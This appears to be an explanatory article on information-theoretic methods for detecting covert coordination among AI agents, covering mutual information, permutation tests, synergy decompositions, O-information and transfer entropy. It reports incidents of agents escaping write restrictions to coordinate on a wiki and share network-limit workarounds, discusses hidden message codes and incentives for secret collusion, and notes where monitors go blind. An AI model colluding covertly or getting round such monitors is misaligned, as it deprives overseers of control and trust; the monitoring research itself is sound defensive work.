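# Detecting Covert Coordination among AI Agents with Synergy, Transfer Entropy and Related Information Measures

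## What is covert coordination, and what could an information measure see of it?

Covert coordination among AI agents is joint behaviour that depends on information the agents share and that their overseer does not recognise as coordination. Detecting it became a problem when companies began to run AI systems in groups that exchange messages while they negotiate, trade, write software or search the web. An overseer who reads the messages will miss some of the coordination, so researchers have turned to statistics, particularly information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty and dependence in bits.

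The two information measures that matter most for detecting covert coordination are synergy and transfer entropy. Synergy is the information about a target that several sources provide only jointly. Transfer entropy is how much one process's past helps predict another's next step, beyond what the other's own past provides. Both build on a simpler quantity, mutual information. Interest in such tools is recent and partly driven by funding. In *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for ways to detect undesirable coordination from partial observations of what agents do and write. In another call, it suggests information-theoretic measures as one possible basis for such methods.

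### Agents, monitors and collusion

An agent is an AI system that observes, chooses actions and may send messages. It can be a program trained to play a game or a language model working through a task. A monitor is a person or program that tries to detect covert coordination from the records available to it.

Writers disagree about what turns coordination into collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls collusion undesired cooperation. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines it as coordination that departs from the rules the designer intended, and calls it secret when the agents use hidden channels that look innocuous. A reply to the forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* defines it entirely by secrecy. On that view, AIs that code together are cooperating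 as long as they would happily tell an outsider what they are doing, and colluding once they want to keep their message board secret.

Secrecy alone is a poor criterion for a monitor, though, because two coding agents may settle on a private shorthand that saves words and harms nobody, and two sellers may fix a price in full view. It is cleaner to define covertness and collusion separately. Coordination is covert when the overseer does not see it as coordination. It is collusion when some agents coordinate toward a goal that conflicts with the task they were given or with the interests of others.

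Collusion and secrecy can easily occur together. Motwani and colleagues argue this by splitting an agent's score into how well it meets its main goal and a penalty for breaking the conditions attached to that goal. If honest trading earns 10 points, collusion earns 12, and an agent caught colluding loses 5, then open collusion nets 7 and secret collusion 12. Any training process that rewards the score therefore favours secret collusion over both open collusion and honesty. A badly specified objective is enough to produce this result, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

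### Three forms of collusion

What carries the collusion decides which records could expose it. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) separates three forms.

Agents may agree in readable words. For example, one seller might write to another that both should hold the price at a certain level, and a monitor that reads the message can catch them.

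The agents may instead agree over a private channel. This can be a separate line that the monitor cannot read. In the experiments of *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), for example, a group of language-model agents must reach one decision, and the colluders can talk without the others seeing. The channel can also be hidden inside the public messages, if sender and receiver share a key or a convention that gives ordinary sentences a second meaning. When such a code leaves the messages distributed exactly like innocent ones, a monitor that reads only messages does no better than chance.

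Shared incentives can also produce collusion without any messages. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which simple learning programs set prices against each other in a standard oligopoly game. The programs came to charge more than the competitive price, although they had no explicit communication and nobody had coded them to collude. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which language-model pricing agents also settled on prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. Among human firms, this is usually called tacit collusion, in which each firm watches the others' moves and matches them.

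### A message board on a German wiki

A case from 2026 shows agents coordinating in a way their developers had not planned. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reported about 18,000 posts, most of them on a little-used German wiki, by autonomous agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had to answer timed questions by looking things up on the web. Their set-up let them read the internet but blocked writing to it. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. On 20 June one agent posted a trick for getting past the network limits, and fourteen minutes later another reported that it had worked. OpenAI later called the incident misalignment, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Anyone who opened the pages could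 read the posts, so the case is not evidence of a hidden code.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the researchers soon added ten more websites to their report. Volunteers could read what agents had posted on newly found sites, but in most cases they did not know who had run the agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used filenames in a package manager as a message board while they attacked the company Hugging Face, and instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model that coordinated through public code repositories across separate evaluation runs. In both incidents, the evaluators had meant the agents to work independently. Independence has a precise meaning in statistics, so a monitor can test for it.

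### What a monitor may hold

A monitor can compute a measure only from variables it has on record. Six kinds of record are relevant, and a market with two AI sellers illustrates what each would contain.

| Record | In a market with two AI sellers |
|---|---|
| Messages | Texts the sellers send to each other or to buyers |
| Actions | The price each seller sets in each round |
| Timing | When each price or message appears |
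| Outcomes | Units sold and profits earned |
| Prompts | The instructions each seller received |
| Internal states | The activations inside each model while it writes or chooses |

Few monitors have access to all six. Von Arx and colleagues had the posts and their times, but not the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), which stayed inside OpenAI. Experimenters can give their monitors more data. The monitor in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* receives every agent's public message in every round, along with the agent's internal activations as it wrote the message. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes a monitor that links the private internal states of AI bidders in an auction to their public actions.

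Monitors also differ in what they are allowed to do. Motwani and colleagues separate passive monitors, which only read, from active ones, which can insert messages or change an agent's internal state. An active monitor can therefore run experiments on the agents instead of relying only on patterns in the record.

### Measuring dependence in bits

Take two sellers, A and B, who choose either a high or a low price in each round. Each picks the high price half the time. The entropy of A's price is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks:

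H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible prices and p(a) is the probability of each. Two equally likely prices give 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A seller who always charged the high price would have an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is how many bits one variable tells about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. One way to compute it is to add the separate entropies and subtract the entropy of the pair:

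I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

If the sellers choose independently, all four combinations of prices are equally common. If their prices match in 90% of rounds, the two combinations that don't match make up only 10%.

| | Both high | Both low | A high, B low | A low, B high | Entropy of the pair | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits | 0 bits |
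| Agreement in 90% of rounds | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

With 90% agreement, someone who has seen A's price still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about B's, down from 1 bit.

Sellers who *disagree* in 90% of rounds also score 0.53 bits, which is useful for a monitor looking for a cartel whose members take turns charging the low price. But the measure depends on variation. If two sellers both charge the high price in every round, as a complete cartel would, their prices have zero entropy and therefore zero mutual information, so a score of zero does not rule out collusion.

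A high score can mislead as well. Suppose both sellers watch a public forecast of demand, which is high or low equally often. Each follows the forecast in about 94.7% of rounds and departs from it in the rest, at random and independently of the other. Their prices then match in about 90% of rounds, and the mutual information between them is again about 0.53 bits, even though neither seller watches the other.

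Conditional mutual information, written I(A;B|F), handles this case. It measures how much knowing A still reduces uncertainty about B, on average, once a third variable F is known. To compute it, the monitor groups the rounds by forecast, calculates the mutual information within each group, and averages the results, weighted by each group's share of the rounds. The sellers' departures are independent within both the high-forecast and the low-forecast rounds, so the result is 0 bits. The monitor can make this correction only if it has a record of the forecast, and otherwise its measurement remains 0.53 bits.

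Conditioning on a third variable can also reveal dependence that the mutual information between two variables misses, and synergy measures use this effect. Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information. For the sellers, it would be the information that A's past prices provide about B's next price, given B's own past prices.

### From a number to a test

The figures above assume known probabilities. A monitor must estimate them from a finite number of rounds, in which even independent sellers will usually agree slightly more or less often than chance predicts. The estimated mutual information is then above zero even though the sellers are not linked, so the monitor has to decide how large a value should count as evidence of a link.

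A permutation test checks whether the estimated mutual information between A's and B's prices is higher than chance would produce. The null hypothesis is that A and B set their prices independently. The monitor makes surrogate data by keeping A's prices in order and shuffling B's at random, then computes the mutual information again. The shuffle preserves how often B charged each price but breaks any round-by-round link with A's prices. Repeating it many times gives the spread of values that chance alone produces. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give mutual information at least as high as the real data, and a small p-value is evidence against independence.

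Suppose that each seller charged the high price in exactly half the rounds and that their prices matched in 80% of all rounds, which gives an estimate of 0.28 bits. Over 10 rounds, there are 252 ways to arrange B's prices, and 52 of them (21%) score at least 0.28 bits, so chance could easily produce this result. Over 20 rounds, the same 80% match rate gives the same 0.28 bits, but only 2.3% of the arrangements score that high. This is below the 5% threshold commonly used to reject the null hypothesis, so most monitors would take notice.

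A test's false-positive rate is the share of cases without a link that it flags, and its power is the share of cases with a real link that it flags. For example, a simple test could flag a run of 20 rounds if the sellers agree in 15 or more rounds, or in 5 or fewer. It would flag about 4% of runs in which independent sellers each toss a fair coin, and about 80% of runs in which the sellers' true rate of agreement is 80%. If the true rate is only 60%, the power drops to about 13%, and a run that isn't flagged is then very weak evidence that no link exists.

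False positives increase with the size of the group. A market of 100 bidders, the largest in *Beyond the Transcript*, contains 4,950 pairs. A monitor that tested every pair at a false-positive rate of 5% should expect about 250 false alarms even if no two bidders had any link. The 5% rate also holds only if rounds are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, because otherwise the shuffled copies are not a fair comparison. Rounds may not be interchangeable if agents learn between them.

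### Dependence, communication and collusion

A small p-value is evidence that A's prices and B's prices depend on each other, but the monitor usually wants to decide something else. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, the monitor decides whether nobody colludes or some group of agents colludes from some round on. This still requires deciding, for example, whether a failed attempt counts as collusion and whether the alarm must come before the group votes.

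Agents' actions can be statistically dependent even when the agents don't communicate. Sellers who follow the same forecast move together without exchanging anything, and copies of one model that start from the same prompt may do the same. But the pricing programs in Calvano's simulations colluded without explicit communication, so a monitor designed to detect only messages would have missed the collusion.

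Agents can also communicate without colluding. The comparison groups in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* include agents who coordinate honestly in a private channel and agents who refuse an instruction to collude. The honest coordinators share information out of the monitor's view and act on it together, so a measure of dependence between their votes could be as high as for colluding agents.

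## What is synergy, and why do its measures disagree?

Synergy is information that sources provide only jointly, so a monitor that tests agents two at a time can miss it completely. For example, in a market with three sellers, A and B each toss a fair coin every round to choose a high or a low price. C charges the high price when A's and B's prices differ and the low price when they match.

| A's price | B's price | C's price | Share of rounds |
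|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | 25% |
| High | Low | High | 25% |
| Low | High | High | 25% |
| Low | Low | Low | 25% |

C's price is high in half of the rounds where A's is high and in half of the rounds where A's is low, so A's price gives 0 bits of information about C's. The same is true of B's price and C's. A and B toss separate coins, so their prices are also independent of each other. But A's and B's prices together determine C's, so together they give 1 bit of information about it. C's rule is the logical function exclusive-or, and *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of example to show that three variables can depend on one another even when every pair of them is independent.

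### Three equations, four unknowns

The usual framework for measuring synergy is partial information decomposition, or PID, which Williams and Beer (2010) proposed in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. It takes the total information that two sources, A and B, give about a target T and splits it into four parts:

- redundancy R, which A and B each give by themselves
- unique information U_A, which only A gives
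- unique information U_B, which only B gives
- synergy S, which only the pair gives.

Three equations tie these parts to mutual informations that a monitor can compute:

I(T;A) = R + U_A

I(T;B) = R + U_B

I(T;A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S

In the exclusive-or market, with C's price as the target, the left-hand sides of the three equations are 0, 0 and 1 bit. If no part can be negative, R, U_A and U_B must all be 0 by the first two equations, so the third gives S = 1 bit.

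Most cases are less tidy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example in which the target is three fair coin tosses. One source holds the first toss, the second toss and a scrambled version of the third. The other holds the second toss and the key that unscrambles the third. The natural reading is 1 bit of unique information (the first toss), 1 bit of redundancy (the second) and 1 bit of synergy (the third). The left-hand sides of the three equations are 2, 1 and 3 bits, which fit this reading but fit equally well with 2 unique bits in the first source, 1 unique bit in the second, and no redundancy or synergy. Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so we have to define one of the parts and get the rest by subtraction.

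One quantity needs no such definition. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

S − R = I(T;A,B) − I(T;A) − I(T;B)

This difference is called interaction information, or whole-minus-sum synergy, and neuroscientists have long used it to measure synergy. It does so poorly when both synergy and redundancy are present. In the coin-toss example it is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, because the bit of synergy and the bit of redundancy cancel. The problem is worse in larger systems. Williams and Beer show that, with three sources, interaction information is +1 bit both when the target depends on all three jointly, as in a three-way exclusive-or, and when all three are copies of the target.

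The equations also imply that I(T;A|B) = U_A + S. A conditional mutual information, and therefore transfer entropy, adds unique and synergistic information together.

### Three ways to fill the gap

Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy. They start from specific information, which is how much a source reduces the surprise of one particular outcome t, on average over the source values a that occur with it:

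I(T=t;A) = Σ p(a|t) [log₂ 1/p(t) − log₂ 1/p(t|a)]

For each outcome, they take whichever source gives less, and then average over outcomes:

R = Σ p(t) min{I(T=t;A), I(T=t;B)}

This is the minimum specific information, usually written I_min. Working outcome by outcome matters because two sources can give the same amount of information on average, but about different outcomes.

A simpler definition skips the outcomes and takes the smaller of the two mutual informations:

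R = min{I(T;A), I(T;B)}

This is minimum mutual information, or MMI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) calls it canonical for Gaussian variables and notes that for other variables it is still an upper bound on redundancy. The bound follows from the first two equations, because an R larger than either mutual information would make a unique part negative. Since S − R is fixed, maximizing redundancy also maximizes synergy, so MMI always gives the highest synergy score that the equations allow.

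*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) starts with unique information instead, and ties it to decisions. Suppose Alice sees only A, Bob sees only B, and both must act before they learn T. A has unique information about T if there is some game, with payoffs that depend on T and on the action, in which Alice can expect to earn more than Bob. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as a requirement that Alice be able to prove she knows something Bob does not.

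How well Alice does in such a game depends only on how A relates to T, and Bob's results depend only on how B relates to T. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that unique information should depend on those two pairings and nothing else. They therefore consider every joint distribution Q that keeps both pairings as they are in the data, and take the smallest conditional mutual information among them:

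U_A = min over Q of I_Q(T;A|B)

If some arrangement consistent with both pairings makes A useless to someone who already has B, Alice cannot prove an advantage in any game, and U_A is 0. The minimisation is a convex problem, so a computer can usually solve it, though only for two sources. Among all non-negative continuous measures that depend only on the two pairings, this one gives the lowest redundancy and the lowest synergy. MMI gives the highest of both, so the other measures in that family, including I_min, fall between the two.

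Gomes and Figueiredo (2024), in *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, dispute this premise. They agree with earlier researchers that redundancy should also depend on how the sources relate to each other. In the exclusive-or market, A's price and B's price each appear independent of C's when paired with it separately. These two pairings alone cannot rule out a round in which A and B both charge the low price and C charges the high one, although no such round ever occurs.

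### Two agents that ignore each other

The choice of definition matters most in a case that any monitor of AI agents will encounter. Two agents, A and B, run side by side many times. At the start of each run, each agent tosses its own fair coin to pick a high or low price, then repeats that price throughout the run. Neither agent observes the other. The monitor takes their current prices as the sources and their joint next state (both next prices together) as the target.

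The joint next state has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. The current prices determine the next state, so I(T;A,B) = 2 bits. Either price alone determines half of it, so I(T;A) = I(T;B) = 1 bit.

For MMI, redundancy is the smaller of 1 and 1, which is 1 bit.

I_min also gives a redundancy of 1 bit. The outcome "A high, B low" has probability 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits. Seeing A's high price leaves two equally likely outcomes and lowers the surprise to 1 bit, so A gives 1 bit of specific information. B's low price also gives 1 bit, so the minimum is 1 bit, and it is the same for the other three outcomes.

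The joint next state contains both A's price and B's price, so only the true distribution keeps both pairings. The minimisation in the Bertschinger definition therefore has only one candidate. Given B's price, A's price is still uncertain by 1 bit, and the joint next state reveals it, so I(T;A|B) = 1 bit and U_A = 1 bit.

Subtraction supplies the remaining parts:

| Part | I_min | MMI | Bertschinger definition |
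|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy R | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Unique to A | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Unique to B | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Synergy S | 2 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 0 − 1 − 1 = 0 |

Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, describe the same case as a circuit whose two wires never touch, and call the bit of synergy "palpably strange". Gomes and Figueiredo trace the problem to confusing the amount of information with its content. I_min and MMI treat A's bit and B's bit as identical because they are the same size, although one is about A's future and the other about B's. The difference shows in the game of Alice and Bob, where Alice always wins a bet on A's next price and Bob wins it half the time.

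There is also a reasonable case for the answer of 1 bit. *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) defines synergy as the most information about the target that someone could release from the sources without revealing anything about any single source. In this example, announcing whether the two agents will charge the same price next round releases 1 bit about their joint next state without revealing either agent's price. This measure therefore also puts the synergy at 1 bit. That bit is a real property of the pair, but it doesn't result from anything the agents did to each other.

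### What a positive score can mean

The dispute over the word matters less to a monitor than the fact that a raw positive synergy score does not show that agents interact. The further cases below strengthen this point. In the rows whose target is the joint next state, the agents repeat their opening prices, and only the relationship between those prices changes from row to row.

| Agents and target | I_min synergy | MMI synergy | Bertschinger synergy |
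|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prices; joint next state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prices match in 90% of runs; joint next state | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Prices always match; joint next state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never both low, other combinations equally likely; joint next state | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Independent votes; a deal needs both to accept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent prices; whether they match | 1 | 1 | 1 |

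Under I_min and MMI, agents that ignore each other have higher synergy than agents whose prices match in 90% of runs, and a perfect cartel has zero synergy. Rosas and colleagues found the same pattern with their own measure. For two binary sources whose target is their own joint state, synergy is highest when the sources are independent fair coins. A monitor that raised an alarm at high synergy would therefore flag the independent agents and miss the cartel.

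The Bertschinger definition avoids that mistake by counting the sellers' dependence as redundancy. With 90% agreement, redundancy is 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information between the two prices. In these cases, the monitor learns nothing from the decomposition that it couldn't learn from mutual information alone.

When the target is the joint next state, all three measures can fail to distinguish agents that interact from agents that ignore each other. Suppose each agent copies the other's last price instead of repeating its own. The agents now interact, but the joint next state holds the same two bits in the opposite order. None of the three measures depends on how the target's values are labelled, so all of them give the same scores as they did for the agents that ignored each other. To tell these cases apart, a monitor has to look at each agent's next move separately and check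 whose past predicts it.

The last two rows of the table concern the target. When a deal needs both agents to accept, their votes have half a bit of synergy about the outcome under all three definitions, even if each agent votes by tossing a coin. The rule for closing deals creates this synergy. A macro signal, a single number that a monitor computes from the whole group, can also create synergy, because its formula may combine the agents in a way that no single agent's behaviour predicts.

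A monitor can interpret a score better by comparing it with one from agents that certainly did not interact. Here, it could create surrogate data by pairing A's record from one run with B's record from another, which preserves each agent's own habits. The surrogate score for the repeating agents is 1 bit under MMI. A real score of 1 bit is therefore unremarkable, while the nearly matching sellers' 0.47 bits is unusually low. Shuffling each agent's prices across runs, separately at each step, would be a bad substitute because it would also destroy the agents' habit of repeating themselves. The surrogate score would drop to about 0, and the independent agents would wrongly appear to be coordinating.

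Riedl and Rosas describe a test for groups of agents that uses the joint next state of each pair as its target, and they report that applying it to language models gave the same result with I_min and with MMI. Both measures give 1 bit of synergy to agents that ignore each other, so their agreement is weak support for interaction. The case for interaction therefore depends mainly on the comparison with surrogate data.

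### How often the measures agree

The examples above are deliberately extreme, and the measures agree much better on randomly chosen systems. Rosas and colleagues sampled random probability distributions, spread evenly from nearly predictable to nearly random, and computed each one's synergy under six definitions.

Four of the six measures agreed closely, with a correlation above 0.94 between every pair. These were I_min, the Bertschinger definition, a measure based on shared changes in surprise, and one based on which dependencies a model must include. Rosas and colleagues' own disclosure measure had correlations of around 0.70 with the rest and tended to give lower synergy. A measure by Finn and Lizier, which decomposes each individual outcome, had correlations of around 0.50 and tended to give higher synergy. Rosas and colleagues suspect that its synergy is higher because it allows redundant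 or unique information to be negative, which inflates the remaining terms. MMI was not in the comparison.

A correlation of 0.94 is reassuring for ranking arbitrary systems by synergy, but much less so for monitoring agents. Agents that stick to their own habits are not random draws from the space of distributions, and I_min and the Bertschinger definition differ by a full bit on them. The paper describes its sampling for binary variables, and a binary target has too few values to represent the joint next state of two agents, so the comparison probably left out the case where the disagreement is worst.

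### Properties that cannot hold together

Williams and Beer began a list of conditions that any sensible measure of redundancy must satisfy. The order of the sources should not matter, the redundancy of a single source with itself should be its mutual information with the target, and adding a source should never increase redundancy. I_min, MMI and the Bertschinger definition all satisfy these conditions for two sources, so the conditions don't determine which measure to use.

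Harder, Salge and Polani (2013) proposed a further requirement, the identity axiom. When the target consists of the two sources together, their redundancy should equal their mutual information. Two independent agents would then have no redundancy about their joint state, as intuition suggests. The Bertschinger definition satisfies this axiom, but I_min and MMI violate it.

*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three sources, no measure can satisfy both the Williams–Beer axioms and the identity axiom while keeping every part non-negative. The exclusive-or market shows why. Let the target be all three prices together, which carry 2 bits because any two determine the third.

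1. Any two sellers' prices are independent, and together they are equivalent to the whole target. By the identity axiom, they have 0 bits of redundancy.
2. A's price is also fully determined by B's and C's together. By the same axiom, A on one side and the pair B and C on the other share 1 bit.
3. The same holds for B against A and C, and for C against A and B. That makes three separate parts of 1 bit each.
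4. The target has only 2 bits in total, so some other part must be −1 bit or lower.

No measure can have every desired property. I_min keeps all parts non-negative for any number of sources but violates identity. The Bertschinger definition has both properties but works only for two sources. Other measures allow negative parts, which are hard to interpret. Gomes and Figueiredo point to a measure by Kolchinsky that gives −0.25 bits of synergy when two sources are never both "on" and the target is their joint state. The sellers who never both charge the low price have the same distribution, so four published definitions put their synergy at 0.67, 0.33, 0 and −0.25 bits.

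*Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) takes another approach and leaves out redundancy altogether. It treats the sources as players who earn information together and gives each group of sources a fair share of the total, using a method like the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a coalition's winnings. The shares are never negative and satisfy a version of the identity axiom. However, the method doesn't measure how much of the information is duplicated, which would help a monitor looking for agents that copy each other.

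Riedl and Rosas conclude that no definition of synergy is best everywhere and that researchers should choose one to suit their data and problem. This is reasonable advice, but someone who wants a positive result could use it to justify picking whichever definition gives one. A monitor should therefore choose the definition, the target and the surrogate before looking at the scores.

### Too many terms

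Two sources have four parts. Three sources have 18, because information can now take forms such as "available from A alone, and also from B and C together, but not from B or C alone". In general, each part corresponds to a collection of groups of sources in which no group contains another, and the number of such collections explodes:

| Sources | Parts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
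| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 |
| 8 | more than 5 × 10²² |

Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit for PID at about five variables. A group of ten agents is far beyond that, so anyone who applies PID to such a group has to simplify the analysis, and each way of simplifying it misses something different.

A common approach is to decompose every pair or triplet of agents and then take the mean or median of the results. Ten agents have only 45 pairs and 120 triplets, so this is easy to compute. But if a target is the three-way exclusive-or of three agents, each pair provides 0 bits about it, so an analysis of pairs misses the dependence.

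Rosas and colleagues offer a "backbone" decomposition that has only as many terms as there are sources. They ask how much information about the target one could release while revealing nothing about any single source, then nothing about any pair, and so on up to the full set. Each term is the drop in that amount when the next restriction is added. For a target that is the three-way exclusive-or of its sources, the whole bit appears in the third term. The terms are never negative, and they show how large a group must be before its information appears, but not which agents belong to it. Like the disclosure measure, the backbone assigns independent agents a bit of synergy about their joint next state.

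Another option is to keep the whole-minus-sum difference and extend it to many sources by subtracting each source's mutual information with the target from the total. This takes little computation, but it subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. Suppose ten agents all know one bit of the target and jointly determine a second bit that none of them has alone. The total is 2 bits and the single contributions add up to 10, so the score is −8 bits despite the bit of synergy. Griffith and Koch show that the measure underestimates synergy and that the gap can widen as sources are added. A positive score therefore shows that some synergy is present, but a negative score is little evidence either way.

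### O-information

The last shortcut, O-information, doesn't require a target. *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) introduced it as a single number for a whole group of variables. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does.

It is the difference between two older measures of overall dependence. Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group. Dual total correlation is the entropy of the whole group minus whatever uncertainty each variable keeps once all the others are known. For n variables, with H(X) as the entropy of the group and H(X₋ᵢ) as the entropy of the group without variable i, the difference works out as

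Ω = (n − 2) H(X) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(X₋ᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all n variables.

Suppose three sellers always charge the same price as each other, high or low with equal probability. The entropy is 1 bit for one seller's price, for any two sellers' prices together, and for all three together. So Ω = 1 × 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1 bit, which means redundancy dominates.

In the exclusive-or market, the group has 2 bits of entropy, each seller has 1 bit, and any two sellers together have 2 bits. So Ω = 1 × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 bit, and synergy dominates.

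For three variables, O-information equals redundancy minus synergy under any definition of redundancy, so the monitor doesn't have to choose one. It also gives a sensible result for the two independent agents. Their current and next prices are four variables with 1 bit of entropy each and 2 bits in total, and removing any one variable leaves 2 bits. The O-information is therefore 2 × 2 + 4 × (1 − 2) = 0.

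O-information can add to tests of pairs but cannot replace them, because it can be zero even when sellers are coordinating. It is zero for any system made up of separate pairs, so four sellers who form two separate price-fixing pairs score 0, the same as four honest sellers. *Quantifying high-order interdependencies on individual patterns via the local O-information* (2021) counts this property as an advantage, because the measure then responds only to dependence among three or more variables. Positive and negative values can also cancel. If three sellers always match and three others follow the exclusive-or rule, the six together score +1 − 1 = 0.

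For a group of ten agents, the formula needs only 21 entropies, but one is the joint entropy of all ten. If each agent has two possible prices, the group has 1,024 possible joint states. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* warns that estimating these quantities from data is considerably harder than defining them.

O-information also doesn't account for time unless the researcher builds it in. *Quantifying dynamical high-order interdependencies from the O-information* (Stramaglia, Scagliarini and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that measures the information groups of variables carry about the system's future, correcting for lagged interactions and common effects. In recordings of neurons, it identified synergistic groups that included cells earlier analysis had set aside because they carried little relevant information individually. A monitor that first discarded every agent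 whose own behaviour predicted nothing could miss members of a coordinating group in the same way.

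## What does transfer entropy show about who influences whom?

Two sellers who keep repeating their own opening prices get the same synergy score as two sellers who copy each other's last price. Transfer entropy can separate the two pairs because it looks at one seller's next price at a time. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined the transfer entropy from B to A as this conditional mutual information:

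TE(B→A) = I(Aₜ₊₁; Bₜ⁽ˡ⁾ | Aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here Aₜ₊₁ is A's price in the next round, Bₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is B's last l prices, and Aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is A's last k prices. Written out in probabilities, this is

TE(B→A) = Σ p(aₜ₊₁, aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, bₜ⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [p(aₜ₊₁ | aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, bₜ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(aₜ₊₁ | aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)]

The fraction compares two predictions of A's next price, one from both sellers' pasts and one from A's past alone. If B's past never changes the prediction, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the transfer entropy is 0. TE(B→A) and TE(A→B) can differ.

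Before Schreiber, researchers mostly used time-delayed mutual information, I(Aₜ₊₁; Bₜ). Like transfer entropy, it relates B's price to A's next price, but it also counts information already in A's own past prices.

### How much history to include

With both history lengths set to 1, transfer entropy is 0 in both directions if the sellers repeat their own prices, because A's last price already determines its next one, and likewise for B. If they copy each other and chose their opening prices by separate coin tosses, B's last price determines A's next price, while A's own last price gives no information about it. The transfer entropy is 1 bit in each direction, so the monitor can tell the two pairs apart.

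With k = 2, the difference disappears. Sellers who copy each other return to the same prices every second round, so A's price from two rounds back predicts its next one perfectly. The transfer entropy drops to 0, although each seller's price depends entirely on the other's. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses this kind of mutual copying to argue that transfer entropy does not measure causal strength.

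Too short a history causes the opposite error. Suppose A follows a fixed cycle of high, high, low, low, and B copies A one round late. Given only A's last price, its next price is equally likely to be high or low. B's last price is A's price from two rounds back, which is always the opposite of A's next price. With k = 1, the transfer entropy from B to A is therefore 1 bit, even though A ignores B. With k = 2, it is correctly 0.

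Schreiber suggests l = k or l = 1, and usually prefers l = 1 because it takes less computation. With two possible prices, a monitor must estimate the probabilities of 8 combinations when k = l = 1 and 2,048 when k = l = 5. B's influence may also take several rounds to appear, so *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* recommends repeating the calculation for different delays and using the one that gives the highest transfer entropy.

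### Unique and synergistic transfer

Suppose B now tosses a coin to set its price in every round. A keeps its price if B's was low and switches if B's was high, so A's next price is the exclusive-or of the two current prices.

A's next price is high half the time whatever B last charged, so the delayed mutual information is 0. A's own last price doesn't help predict its next one either. But the two last prices together determine A's next price, so knowing both raises the probability of predicting it correctly from 0.5 to 1. The fraction in the formula is therefore 2 for every combination of prices, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the transfer entropy from B to A is 1 bit. The transfer entropy from A to B is 0, because B's coin flips don't depend on A's prices.

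Partial information decomposition explains why delayed mutual information and transfer entropy disagree. It separates the information that the two sellers' past prices provide about A's next price into parts. Both measures include the part unique to B's past. Williams and Beer showed in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) that delayed mutual information also includes the redundancy, which is the information the two pasts share, while transfer entropy instead includes the synergy, which is the information they provide only in combination. This difference arises because transfer entropy conditions on A's past, which removes the redundancy but adds the synergy.

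| Rule | Delayed mutual information | Transfer entropy from B to A | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copies B's last price, which B chose by coin toss | 1 | 1 | Unique to B |
| Both sellers alternate between high and low, in step | 1 | 0 | Redundant |
| A switches price whenever B's was high | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

Williams and Beer call the unique part state-independent transfer, because B's effect is the same whatever state A is in, and the synergistic part state-dependent transfer. One rule can produce both. If A copies B after charging a low price itself and tosses a coin after charging a high one, the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits, of which about 0.19 bits is unique to B and 0.31 bits is synergistic.

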